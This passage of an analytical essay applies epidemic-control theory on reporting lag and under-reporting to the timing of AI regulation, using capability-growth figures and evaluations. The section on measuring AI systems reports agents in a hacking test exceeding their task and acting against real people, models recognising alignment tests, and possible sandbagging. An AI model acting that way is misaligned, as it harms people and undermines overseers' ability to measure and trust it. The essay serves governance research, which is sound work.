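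The two sides are therefore closer than their language suggests. Bommasani and colleagues object to committing heavily on weak evidence, and most process rules commit a government to little. In the example above, a government would adopt such a rule to shorten the study from four doublings to two. Casper and colleagues concede that the rules would burden developers and that the information could lead to stricter regulation later, but they answer that any such regulation would come about because the evidence had persuaded people. That is convincing on that point, but it leaves open what a government should do if the reports are inconclusive and the systems keep improving.

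The harm from waiting also depends on who bears it. Dangerfield and colleagues point out that a forest manager who decides against controlling a disease passes the risk on to the neighbours. Bengio and colleagues see a similar problem in AI, where many of the harms would fall on people other than the developer. Suppose a developer in the earlier example would bear the full loss of 10 units from acting but only a quarter of the extra damage. With the perfect study, it would prefer to wait until D reached 160, which is five doublings, whereas society as a whole should accept no more than three. A developer can therefore sincerely judge that the evidence is worth waiting for even when waiting is not worthwhile for everyone else.

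### What waiting would reveal, and how soon

Whether to wait for evidence about AI depends on what kind of evidence is coming. Testing a model before release can take days or weeks, which is quick enough for most purposes. But Bengio and colleagues report that such tests do not reliably find dangerous abilities, and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Repeating a test that a model can recognise may add very little information. Records of real use are more realistic, but they arrive only after the model has been released and some of the harm has been done. Some questions may be answerable only by building a more capable system, in which case pausing development would also delay the answers.

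Waiting without incident reveals little about the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe. Casper and colleagues recall that the space shuttle Challenger had made nine successful flights before the launch that destroyed it in 1986. Suppose an engineer had initially thought the shuttle equally likely to be safe or to have a 1 in 25 chance of disaster on each flight. Even a shuttle that dangerous would complete nine flights 69% of the time, so the successes should have lowered the engineer's probability that it was dangerous only from 50% to 41%. Nine months without an AI catastrophe are similarly weak evidence that none is coming, particularly if AI systems became more capable during that time.

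Waiting is easier to justify when someone can name a result that would change the decision. For example, a trial could compare how well novices carry out the practical steps of a biological experiment with and without a model's help, and its results could lead an overseer to tighten or relax a restriction. A general call for more research does not identify any such result. A decision to act can have the same problem, as in the swine flu programme of 1976, when nobody had said what evidence would stop it.

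An overseer can sometimes take a modest precaution while the evidence comes in. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. The companies can remove the safeguards if later tests show the models are harmless, and most users lose little in the meantime. Waiting has little option value when the action is this easy to reverse, so doubt about the danger was a poor reason to leave the safeguards out.

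The answer also has to come in time. Nobody has shown how fast the damage from delay grows. If it doubled every 4.7 months, the doubling time the AI Security Institute estimates for AI hacking abilities, the three doublings in the example would take about 14 months, and a six-month trial would finish well before then. But Bengio and colleagues note that major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, and a government that starts drafting only after the trial must add those years to the wait.

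## How incomplete and delayed measurement postpones action

The authority in the farm model could safely wait partly because it saw every infected farm at once. No health authority sees a human epidemic this completely. Some infected people never take a test, and the others usually take one only after falling ill, so their results arrive days after infection. The reporting fraction, ρ, is the share of infections that appear in the data, and the reporting lag, τ, is the time between an infection and its appearance there. Parag and colleagues show that underreporting and delay both make an authority late to act against a growing epidemic, but that their effects partly cancel out when it decides whether to lift its measures.

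### Why the flaws add up in growth and offset in decline

Suppose an authority means to act when new infections reach a level a, but can only compare a with reported cases. Cases on day t are a fraction ρ of the infections τ days earlier. If infections grow at rate r, then

C(t) = ρ × I(t − τ) = ρ × e^(−rτ) × I(t)

On the day infections reach a, reported cases are still only ρ × e^(−rτ) times a. They have to grow by a factor of e^(rτ)/ρ to catch up, and at rate r this takes

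(1/r) × ln(1/ρ) + τ

The first term equals one doubling time if tests find half of all infections, and 3.3 doubling times if they find one in ten. The second term is the reporting lag.

Suppose an authority wants to close schools when infections reach 500 a day. Its tests find one infection in ten, a week late, and infections double every three days. Reported cases reach 500 a day about 17 days after infections did, and by then about 25,000 people a day are catching the disease.

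In a declining epidemic, incomplete reporting still makes the count too low, but the lag now makes it too high, because the count describes an earlier day when more people were catching the disease. Reported cases are ρ × e^(|r|τ) times current infections, where |r| is the rate of decline. They therefore fall to a earlier than infections do, by

(1/|r|) × ln(1/ρ) − τ

When an epidemic is shrinking, missed infections make an authority lift its measures too early and reporting lag makes it lift them too late, so the timing depends on which effect is larger. The two cancel when, for example, tests find half of all infections and the lag equals the time in which infections halve. In a growing epidemic with an equally long doubling time, the same tests would delay action by two doublings, one from the missed infections and one from the lag.

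The cancellation is often far from exact. In their Covid-19 simulations, Parag and colleagues assume that 38% of infections become reported cases, after 10.8 days on average. At the rates of England's first wave, which grew 21% a day and then shrank 4% a day, reported cases would cross a trigger about 16 days late on the way up and about 13 days early on the way down. Although these errors are similar in days, the authority would act when infections were 21 times the intended level and relax when they were 1.7 times that level.

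An authority that knew ρ, τ and r could correct for this by lowering its trigger. In the school example, it would act at about 10 reported cases a day instead of 500. But Parag and colleagues assume it knows neither ρ nor τ, which is normal early in an outbreak. A trigger that low is also unreliable, because a count that averages 10 typically varies by chance by about 3 in either direction.

How far to lower the trigger under such doubt depends on how bad it would be to act too early or too late. Suppose there is no lag, and the authority thinks its tests are equally likely to find 10% or 40% of infections. When it sees 50 cases a day, there are either 500 or 125 infections a day. If it knows nothing else about the size of the outbreak, the chance that action is warranted is about half. It should act now if its action threshold, η, is below 50%. If η is higher, it should wait until cases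 reach 200 a day, two doublings later. The value of η therefore matters more when data are poor, although poor data do not change η itself.

### What the simulations found

The formulas describe smooth growth with a fixed lag. Parag and colleagues checked them against 1,000 simulated Covid-19 epidemics in which infections, reporting and delays varied at random. At every trigger level they tried, the average lag was more than six times longer during growth than during decline.

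An authority can estimate the reproduction number, R, even when many cases go unreported, because a steady reporting fraction lowers the case curve without changing its growth rate. But missing cases make the estimate less precise. Parag and colleagues measure this loss with Fisher information, which sets a limit on how precise an estimate can be. The share of information that remains is the average share of infections already in the data, weighted toward days when more people were infectious.

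That weighting does harm when an epidemic is growing. Suppose that over five weeks of an outbreak, 40% of infections appear in the data, all of them two weeks late. If infections doubled every week, about 77% of them happened in the last two weeks and none of those are in the data yet, so the authority has roughly 9% of the information that perfect data would give. If infections halved every week, only 10% of them are that recent, and the authority has 36%. With more realistic delays, Parag and colleagues found that the share of information remaining was about a third as large in a growing epidemic as in a declining one. All else equal, a third of the information makes the margin of error about 1.7 times as wide. Tracking the growth rate instead of R would not help, because the same share of information is lost.

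Given the noisy data, the algorithm that decides each week whether a lockdown is worth its cost acted late. With Covid-19 parameters, it started lockdowns two to four weeks late but ended them less than one week late. With Ebola parameters, it started them four to five weeks late and ended them one to two weeks late. The Ebola delays are longer in weeks but do not allow more growth, because Ebola takes about 15 days to pass from one person to the next and Covid-19 about six and a half. The delay in starting is about two to four generations of infection for Covid-19 and about two for Ebola.

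Parag and colleagues assume in their models that everyone mixes with everyone else, and they do not know how local differences would change the result. They also left out newer sources such as sewage testing and genetic sequencing, but they expect the same problem if those data are also late and incomplete.

They conclude that the asymmetry may justify acting proactively when an epidemic is growing, even if that causes more false alarms, and relaxing measures more reactively. The case for acting proactively depends on the consequences as well as the lags, because a late signal doesn't justify acting against something harmless. The advice on relaxing measures is reassuring only when a large epidemic is shrinking. After a false alarm, an authority may have hardly any cases to learn from and will find it much harder to tell whether lifting the measure is safe.

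### Few cases make a rise hard to see

Small case numbers delay detection even when every infection is reported immediately. Parag and Donnelly (2022), in *Fundamental limits on inferring epidemic resurgence in real time*, compared the detection of resurgence, when R rises from below 1 to above it, with that of control, when R falls from above 1 to below it. They simulated 1,000 epidemics of each of five diseases and measured how much later each change could be detected with confidence from the data available at the time than from the whole curve in hindsight. The delay for resurgence was at least five to ten times longer than for control, and was often about as long as one generation of infection.

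Random variation can hide a rise in R when cases are few. If recent infections would produce 25 new cases at an R of 1, they would produce about 30 at an R of 1.2, but a count of that size varies by about 5 by chance. If they would produce 400 cases at an R of 1, the same rise in R would add 80, which is four times the chance variation of about 20. Resurgence usually begins when cases are few, whereas governments usually impose controls when cases are many. Parag and Donnelly point out that a rise in R during a large epidemic would be visible without much delay if it affected most of the cases.

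National totals can hide a rise in some of the infections they count. Imagine that a new variant causes 10% of infections and has an R of 1.5, while the rest have an R of 0.9. The overall R is 0.96, so total infections fall for two generations while the variant's more than double. Something similar can happen when a virus starts spreading in one age group or city. The alpha variant of Covid-19 emerged this way in Britain while case numbers were high.

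Because these limits remain even when reporting is perfect, Parag and Donnelly think authorities would gain more from new kinds of data than from better analysis of case counts. Their model leaves out the contact networks through which people infect each other, and covers only one definition of resurgence. It also leaves out the harm that delays and false alarms cause, and they acknowledge that a delay might be acceptable once an authority has taken the harm of a false alarm into account.

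### Cases, calendars and forecasts

If the data are this poor, an authority might do better to ignore them. Beregi and Parag (2025), in *Optimal algorithms for controlling infectious diseases in real time*, tested that idea on simulated Covid-19 epidemics with an R of 3.5 and no immunity. They compared three ways of deciding:

- a case trigger, which started a lockdown when reported cases passed 2,500 a day and ended it when they fell below 1,500;
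- a schedule, which began on about day 38 and alternated 45 days of lockdown with 9 days of freedom, whatever the data showed;
- a forecast, which estimated R at each review, simulated the next 12 to 14 days under each available measure and chose the one with the lowest expected cost.

The forecasting algorithm could also choose social distancing, which cut R by 50%, compared with 80% for a lockdown. The algorithm aimed to hold infections near 5,000 a day.

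In the tests of reporting delay, forecasting usually controlled the epidemic best and always cost less than the alternatives. The schedule produced lower peaks only when reports took 10.5 to 14 days or more on average and nearly all took the same time, or when reporting was both very low and erratic. Variable delays did less damage than constant ones with the same average, because some reports arrived quickly and gave the algorithm recent data.

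With realistic delays and under-reporting, even the forecasts let infections overshoot, and less frequent reviews made this worse.

| Disease | Peak with a review every 7 days | Peak with a review every 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 | About 5 times the target | About 10 times the target |
| Ebola | About 3 times the target | About 4 times the target |

When every report took almost exactly 21 days, infections peaked at four or five times the target for Ebola and at 100 to 1,000 times the target for Covid-19, which spreads faster.

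Beregi and Parag conclude that delay does more harm than under-reporting. The lag formula suggests one reason, which is that the error from delay grows with the speed of spread. If half of infections go unreported, the true count is twice the reported count at any speed. With a ten-day lag, the true count is twice the reported count if infections double once in that time, but eight times if they double three times. The comparison also understates the harm from under-reporting, because Beregi and Parag adjusted the target for the average share of infections reported, which removed the steady part of the error and left only its random variation.

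The schedule's dates have to be chosen in advance, using estimates of how fast the disease spreads and how well a lockdown works. If either estimate is wrong, the epidemic may get out of control, a risk these tests mostly leave out. The forecasting algorithm kept control when a simulated variant raised R from 3.5 to 4.5 partway through. But in most runs it was given the exact effect of each measure on transmission, and the simulated public's compliance never declined. It was also at a disadvantage, because it did not correct the data for lags or missing cases, as a competent health agency would.

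### Reaction time against doubling time

The delay between an infection and a response includes the time it takes to report the infection, decide on a measure and put it into effect. *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled* (Casella, 2020) uses the engineering theory of feedback to examine how long this total delay can be and still allow the epidemic to be controlled.

The answer depends on what the authority is trying to do. It might try to steer a growing epidemic along a planned path, tightening measures when cases run above the plan and loosening them when they run below it. Each adjustment responds to old data, and while it waits to see the effect, any error in the last adjustment multiplies. For steering to work with a reasonable margin for uncertainty, Casella estimates that

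total delay / doubling time < 0.225

Model fits to the Covid-19 outbreaks in China, Italy, France and the United Kingdom gave a delay of 9 to 12 days, with infections doubling every 4.3 to 5.8 days just before lockdown. The delay was therefore about 1.7 to 2.8 times the doubling time, roughly 8 to 12 times the limit for reliable control. An authority with that delay could reliably control an outbreak only if the reproduction number R stayed below about 1.1, and halving the delay would raise that threshold only to about 1.2.

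The limit does not apply to an authority that only wants to suppress the epidemic. One strong measure that brings R below 1 will work however old the data are, but the authority has to start it well before its hospitals are full. In Italy, reported active cases peaked at 8 times their level on the day of lockdown, and in France at 10 times. If 4% of active cases need intensive care and a country has 4,000 beds for them, it runs out at 100,000 active cases. If cases would grow 8-fold after lockdown, as in Italy, the country should lock down at 12,500, when seven-eighths of those beds are still free.

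Casella admits that no theorem extends his limit to every possible feedback policy, and the later simulations show that it can be exceeded. Beregi and Parag's algorithm brought an epidemic under control with a reporting delay averaging seven days, about ten times the limit for infections that would double about every three days if unchecked. It succeeded because it could impose a lockdown strong enough to reverse growth, but the epidemic had higher peaks and larger swings. So a slow overseer needs stronger measures than a quick one, and a plan that relies on fine adjustments to a fast-growing system is likely to fail.

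### How much waiting is left

The finding that waiting can be worthwhile in the farm model still holds, because the data there were complete and immediate. An authority that saw only 40% of infected farms, about eleven days late, would learn more slowly, which weakens the case for waiting. Its triggers would also go off late. If the outbreak doubled every two weeks, a trigger set at eight infected farms would go off about a month late, when some 34 farms were infected.

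A lag in measurement also leaves less time to wait for better evidence. In the earlier example, a perfect study was worth waiting for if it took no more than three doublings, starting from the true size of the danger. If measurement is two doublings behind, an overseer who thinks it has three doublings to spare has only one. The case for waiting is therefore strongest when measurement is nearly complete and quick compared with the doubling time.

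### Measuring what AI systems can do

For AI, the true quantity is what the most capable system can do at its best, and ρ is the share of this that tests reveal. Drawing out that best performance, called elicitation, takes suitable tools, good instructions and enough computing power. If evaluators provide less of these than a determined user would, they will underestimate what that user can get the system to do. The lag, τ, is the time between a system first having an ability and an overseer reading the test result. Although a model does not improve while evaluators test it, developers keep building better ones.

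Testing can stop altogether. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations while it tightened security. On 1 October, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) announced that the institute could resume most of its evaluation work. If AI hacking abilities double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, they grow by 16% in one month and 34% in two. The pause was probably sensible, but it shows that τ can rise just when a system has proved dangerous.

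A model that recognises a test could lower ρ by holding back. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. A model that suspects a test may still not fail it deliberately, because it may have no reason to hide an ability. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used another AI to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 and judged strategic underperformance unlikely (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025), but GPT-5 is a much older model. Test awareness therefore makes ρ more uncertain but doesn't show how far below 1 it is.

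METR also produces the best-known measure of growth in AI ability, the time horizon. It records how long skilled people take to complete each of a set of mostly software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 131 days, or 4.3 months, since 2023. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the doubling time to about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with public models reaching horizons of up to 27 hours. They also found that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

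Measurement lags partly because tests run out of tasks that are hard enough for new models. In early 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model could do nearly everything in the test set, as Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The top of that range is more than three and a half doublings above the bottom, or about 13 months of growth at the current rate. METR has since added much longer tasks. Without them, ρ would have fallen as models improved, and the lag would have grown without limit. A test whose hardest task takes 30 hours may never reliably measure a 40-hour time horizon, so a trigger set at 40 hours might never go off.

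The growth rate of AI time horizons seems easier to measure than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human testers were systematically faster or slower than typical workers. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of that size shifts the date a trigger fires by 4.3 months. The doubling time may also be less certain than these results suggest, because ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had used stronger testers on harder tasks.

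Tests can also overstate what a model can do. Most of the progress METR tracks is on tasks that a computer can check, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker where success takes judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. If the danger an overseer fears depends on such judgment, a horizon measured on checkable tasks overstates that danger. ρ is then effectively above 1, and the trigger may fire early.

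Time horizons may also not grow in the way infections do. Doubling infections doubles the number of sick people, but a model with twice the time horizon is not necessarily twice as capable or dangerous. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above half an hour, equal multiples of human time corresponded fairly well to equal steps in difficulty. A constant doubling time therefore describes progress on long tasks reasonably well, but we can infer little from it about how harm grows.

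### A trigger that fires 6.6 months late

The lag formula can still give a rough idea of what imperfect tests would do to an AI trigger. Imagine that an overseer wants stronger safeguards once the best AI systems have a true time horizon of 40 hours, about a working week. Its tests show half the true horizon, and results reach it three months late. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the growth rate is (ln 2)/3.6, or 0.19 a month, and the trigger fires late by

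(1/0.19) × ln 2 + 3 = 3.6 + 3 = 6.6 months

The true horizon grows by a factor of 2^(6.6/3.6), or about 3.6, in that time. By the time the tests show 40 hours, the best systems can handle tasks of about 142 hours.

| Share of true horizon shown | Time until results arrive | Delay in crossing the trigger | Growth during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 months | 3.5 months | × 2.0 |
| 50% | 1 month | 4.6 months | × 2.4 |
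| 50% | 3 months | 6.6 months | × 3.6 |
| 50% | 6 months | 9.6 months | × 6.3 |
| 25% | 3 months | 10.2 months | × 7.1 |

The doubling time is estimated from data, but the 40 hours, the share shown and the three months are illustrative. METR measured the doubling time on software tasks, so an ability to help with biological weapons might grow at a different rate. The example also assumes that the share stays constant and that the horizon grows smoothly, when it actually jumps with each new model. It leaves out the decline formula because AI abilities seldom decline, so an overseer will mostly face the case in which the two flaws add up.

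Comparing the delays from incomplete and late measurement suggests where improvement would help most. Under Beregi and Parag's Covid-19 assumptions, infections initially double about every three days, so finding only 30% of them delays action by about five days, while the reporting lag delays it by 10.5. Halving the lag would save about as much time as finding every infection, which is rarely possible, so faster tests are the better aim there. In the AI example, measuring the whole horizon would save 3.6 months and getting the results twice as fast would save only 1.5, so the overseer should improve elicitation first. If the tests already showed most of what models could do, faster results would save more time than better elicitation.

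Holding growth to a planned path through small adjustments would be harder than intervening once at a set threshold. If Casella's limit applied to AI, which nobody has shown, an overseer making those adjustments would have to measure, decide and enforce within about 25 days.

An overseer that accepted the assumptions in the example could compensate by setting its trigger at a measured horizon of 11 hours instead of 40. If the safeguards then took another three months to install, the trigger would have to be about 6 hours. But these corrections are only as accurate as the estimate of ρ. If the tests showed the whole horizon, a trigger of 11 hours would fire at a true horizon of 20, one doubling or 3.6 months too soon. If they showed only a quarter of it, the same trigger would fire at 80 hours, one doubling too late. To choose between those errors, the overseer would have to weigh the harm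 of a false alarm against the risk of another doubling.

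## Where AI development resembles an epidemic and where it does not

An overseer who lowers a trigger to allow for slow and partial tests is treating AI ability as if it grew like an epidemic. Two legal scholars and a mathematician defend a version of that comparison. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance*, reason as follows:

- Some AI risks may spread swiftly and compound, because AI systems interact with each other and with services that people depend on.
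- When a risk compounds, delay multiplies the harm, so acting late can cost orders of magnitude more than acting early.
- Early measures, such as extra safeguards on a model, often have costs that only add up.
- Good evidence about the risk may arrive after action has become more expensive or stopped working.
- Regulators should therefore accept weaker evidence and act earlier.

They hedge most of these steps with "often" or "in certain cases" and leave the question of which AI risks qualify to later work.

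In *Using Complexity to Calibrate Legal Response to Covid-19*, Malcai and Shur-Ofry (2021) start from how courts judge restrictions on liberty. Many courts weigh a restriction against the harm it should prevent and require the mildest measure that would work. This approach suits a steady harm, but Covid-19 spread quickly. The United Kingdom had 13 confirmed cases on 24 February 2020, 677 two weeks later and 12,647 two weeks after that. Closing the border might have worked on the first date but would have achieved almost nothing on the last, when a few more imported cases no longer mattered. Malcai and Shur-Ofry therefore propose an "inverse proportionality test", under which a strict measure is easiest to justify while the harm is small and uncertain. The test would have justified China's decision to test nine million people in October 2020 after finding a dozen cases. It might not have justified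 the border closure that Israel ordered in September 2020, when tens of thousands of people there already had the virus.

The border example works so well because a border closure is nearly useless once the disease is inside. A lockdown still reduces transmission when there are 12,000 cases, and in the model of Morris and colleagues full suppression is the best option left to an authority that is already very late. Keeping an AI model's weights private resembles closing a border, while requiring developers to watch for misuse is more like a lockdown, since it still helps if it starts late. Malcai and Shur-Ofry also reserve their test for risks that multiply, threaten a whole system and spread in a short time, and they warn that other phenomena may move more slowly than a pandemic. AI abilities that double in months meet the speed condition less clearly than infections that double in days.

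### What is growing

Infections are the harm that a health authority wants to prevent, but none of the several quantities growing in AI is a count of harm. Kolt and colleagues support their claim about compounding mainly with figures on AI's inputs. The computing used to train models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024, and the data used to train language models has grown about threefold a year.

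The outputs of AI development follow different curves from its inputs. A model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls as a power of the computing used in training. If the exponent were 0.05, ten times as much computing would reduce the loss by only about 11%. Yet particular abilities can appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. In late 2024 OpenAI's o3 solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, when earlier models had solved 2%. By September 2026, according to a review of AI forecasts by the writer Benjamin Todd, models had reached 94%. Because the score cannot exceed 100%, it can no longer double, however quickly models improve.

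The opposing view centres on the gap between AI's abilities and its effects. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that improving AI methods, building products with them and getting people to adopt those products each have their own speed limit. Factories took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to gain much from electricity, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because safety limited how fast companies could learn on real roads. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals began using it.

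| Quantity | How it has grown | Relation to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Infections | Doubled every 3 days or so in early 2020 | Each one is a harm |
| Computing used to train a model | Doubled every 5 to 6 months, 2010–2024 | An input |
| Time horizon on software tasks | Doubles about every 3.6 months | An ability that people can use well or badly |
| Score on FrontierMath | 2%, then 25%, then 94% | An ability, with a ceiling at 100% |
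| Share of US work hours that involve generative AI | Between 0.5% and 3.5% in August 2024 | Exposure to both harm and benefit |
| Expected harm | Nobody has measured it | The quantity the overseer cares about |

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades, and think that risks, like benefits, come mainly from deployment. If they are right, harm grows much more slowly than time horizons do, and an overseer can safely act later than the horizons suggest. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits.

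Slow adoption protects people only from harms that depend on adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, where they write that an attacker does not need to wait for organisations to change how they work. Their optimism about misuse depends instead on whether AI helps defenders as much as attackers. The claim that AI risks may spread swiftly is therefore most convincing for harms such as hacking, where one person can do damage on the day a model comes out. It is much less convincing for mistakes in hospitals or law firms, which can accumulate only as fast as those institutions adopt the technology.

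A few AI harms could arrive faster than any infection. Kolt and colleagues point out that many products rely on the same underlying model, so its defects appear in all of them. Every copy has the flaw from the start, so it does not need to spread, and the harm jumps when somebody finds a way to exploit it. A growth rate therefore helps an overseer little, and the important date is the model's release. Also, not every feedback loop speeds up AI development. Kolt and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on other models' output became worse.

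### Harm that multiplies, costs that add

Suppose a safeguard costs 10 units a month, and going without it causes an expected harm of 0.1 units a month, which doubles every 3.6 months. The harm will overtake the cost after about two years. An overseer who could see the harm clearly and impose the safeguard overnight should wait until then. If the harm doubled every three days, the wait would be under three weeks. So when harm multiplies while costs only add up, a right time to act is sure to come, but this doesn't show that it has come already. The case for acting now depends on factors that bring that time forward, such as tests that detect harm late, the months needed to prepare a safeguard, or an approaching step that nobody can reverse.

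It also matters whether the costs of acting early only add up. Kolt and colleagues have in mind requiring additional guardrails after interim results from red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out what harm it can do. If the final results are reassuring, a developer can remove the guardrails, and their cost stops growing.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions on who may have a technology tend to escalate. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available abilities are at most a few months behind the best. A government determined to keep an ability out of circulation would have to restrict models with downloadable weights, then online access to capable models, and might end up controlling what researchers can publish. The United States once restricted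 the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

The encryption case shows that acting on a false alarm can mean giving up large benefits, but also that governments can reverse such a policy. The argument about escalation is weak against modest measures. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves place voluntary testing before release low on their scale of extraordinary interventions, and think it could give defenders time to prepare. Kolt and colleagues' claim that the costs of acting early are additive is strong for safeguards that a developer can switch off, but weak for any attempt to indefinitely prevent an ability from spreading.

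### Evidence that comes too late

Malcai and Shur-Ofry describe a case in which early evidence looked stronger than it was. In May 2020, researchers in Oslo examined over 3,000 people who had trained in a gym, found no infections, and concluded that gyms with good hygiene did not add to the spread. The study was later presented to the Israeli parliament as evidence that opening gyms was safe. But Oslo had almost no new cases at the time, so gyms had little virus to spread. Similarly, a year without serious misuse of a weak model is poor evidence about whether a strong one will be misused.

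In AI, the claim that evidence arrives too late is sometimes doubtful. Suppose the final red-teaming results come four weeks after the interim ones. An ability that doubles every 3.6 months grows by about 20% in that time, which seldom justifies a hurried decision. Waiting becomes dangerous if the developer will publish the model's weights before the final results arrive. The interim results should then be enough to act on, because the release is irreversible, and this would be true even if AI were not growing exponentially.

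"Accept weaker evidence" can mean lowering the action threshold η because misses are becoming relatively more harmful, or lowering only the trigger because the data are late and incomplete. Kolt and colleagues do not distinguish between the two. They see advantages in rules that don't specify what information would prompt a regulator to act, since nobody can foresee every contingency. The 1976 swine flu programme, which had no trigger for starting vaccination, showed the drawback of that flexibility.

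### When AI does the research

AI development would resemble an epidemic much more closely if AI systems did most of the work of improving AI. Infected people produce more infected people, and better AI would then produce better AI. A simple model of this feedback is

dA/dt = k × A^φ

where A is AI ability, k is a constant and φ combines two opposing effects. Better AI does more research, which raises φ, but the next improvement may be harder to find, which lowers it. If φ is 1, ability grows exponentially. Otherwise each doubling takes 2^(1 − φ) times as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 3.6 months, the tenth doubling would take just over a year if φ were 0.8, and about a month if φ were 1.2. In the second case the equation reaches infinity after 28 months, which means only that some limit the equation leaves out would have to take over before then.

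Nobody knows the value of φ. A φ above 1 would explain why METR's estimate of the doubling time fell from 4.3 months to 3.6 during 2026, but rising spending on chips and staff, or METR's changes to its set of tasks, could also explain it. On the other hand, models designed useless evaluations for METR, which suggests that AI still lacked some of the judgment that research requires.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI might improve its own methods without limit, but they think automation is more likely to increase gradually than self-improvement is to begin at a single moment. They note that AI development already relies heavily on AI. They also doubt that more research brings proportionally more progress. The number of machine learning papers has doubled in under two years, yet one design, the transformer, has dominated for most of a decade. A study of over a billion citations found that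 new ideas have more difficulty gaining recognition in fields that publish more. Computing power is a further limit. These are reasons to expect a lower φ, but growth can compound even when automation is gradual. An overseer is in trouble if the doubling time keeps shrinking, even if self-improvement has no clear starting date.

Experiments may be the main bottleneck. Suppose researchers spend 60% of a project thinking and writing code, and 40% waiting for experiments to finish on scarce chips. AI that did the thinking and coding ten times as fast would shorten the project to 46% of its original length, making it about 2.2 times as fast. Even if AI did that work instantly, the project would go only 2.5 times as fast.

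Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulates a limit of this kind. A simulated researcher picks one idea at a time to test. With probability β it picks the best idea available, and otherwise it picks at random. A more intelligent researcher has a higher β, but every test takes the same time whoever runs it. If a share r of the available ideas are good, a researcher with β₁ finds the next good one faster than a researcher with β₂ by a factor of

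[β₁ + (1 − β₁) × r] / [β₂ + (1 − β₂) × r]

The factor is 4.8 when β₁ is 0.9, β₂ is 0.1 and one idea in ten is good. It can never exceed 9, the ratio of β₁ to β₂, and it ranged from 1.8 to 8.9 in the full simulations. A researcher that always chose the best idea still needed 902 units of time to finish when tests were slow, as in a physical laboratory, but 9.4 when tests were a hundred times faster, as in purely digital work.

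Luuk built the ceiling into the model by fixing the length of a test and the researcher's intelligence, so the simulation does not show that real AI research has one. AI systems might run many tests at once, find tests that need fewer resources, or get better at choosing tests as they go. Luuk also accepts that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital domains, and most AI research is digital. But large training runs still take weeks and many chips, so AI research probably lies somewhere between the two cases.

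Even a modest speedup matters to an overseer. In the earlier example, the trigger fired 6.6 months late, after the true time horizon had grown 3.6-fold. If automated research doubled the pace of progress, the doubling time would be 1.8 months. The trigger would then fire 4.8 months late, but the horizon would have grown more than sixfold. Overseers therefore have reason to act earlier, and to measure how much of the research AI is doing before the speedup appears in the time horizons.

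### Growth that companies choose

Unlike a virus, which spreads without anyone's permission, a more capable model exists because an identifiable company decided to train it. The overseer can intervene when the company makes that decision and again before release. It can therefore wait longer to restrict a particular model than a health authority could wait to impose a lockdown, as long as it already has the legal power and staff to stop the company. Acquiring those takes years, so the process should start early. Luuk's simulations suggest that such checkpoints are most useful against fast growth. In simulated digital work, requiring slow authorisation for ten of the hundred possible discoveries cut the more intelligent researcher's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, because that researcher spent most of its time waiting for approval.

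Infections benefit nobody, but AI has benefits, and restricting it forgoes more of them as the technology improves. At any given moment, this raises η and favours acting later. Over time, it can favour acting earlier, because a restriction that will be needed anyway does less damage before businesses depend on what it restricts. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe can also favour acting earlier. If few people rely on a new model in its first months, a short delay forgoes little, and their objections apply mainly to restrictions that last longer.

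Competition weakens the case for a developer to act alone. A country that locks down protects its own residents even if its neighbours do nothing, but a developer that stops may prevent little harm if its competitors continue. An intervention that prevents less harm requires a higher η, which favours later action by a single firm and earlier agreement among several.

### Immunity, disguise and second attempts

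An epidemic eventually runs short of people to infect, which limits the harm from waiting. AI progress may also slow if chips, electricity or money run short, but people would still face the abilities AI had already reached. AI therefore has no equivalent of herd immunity, which is a reason to act earlier.

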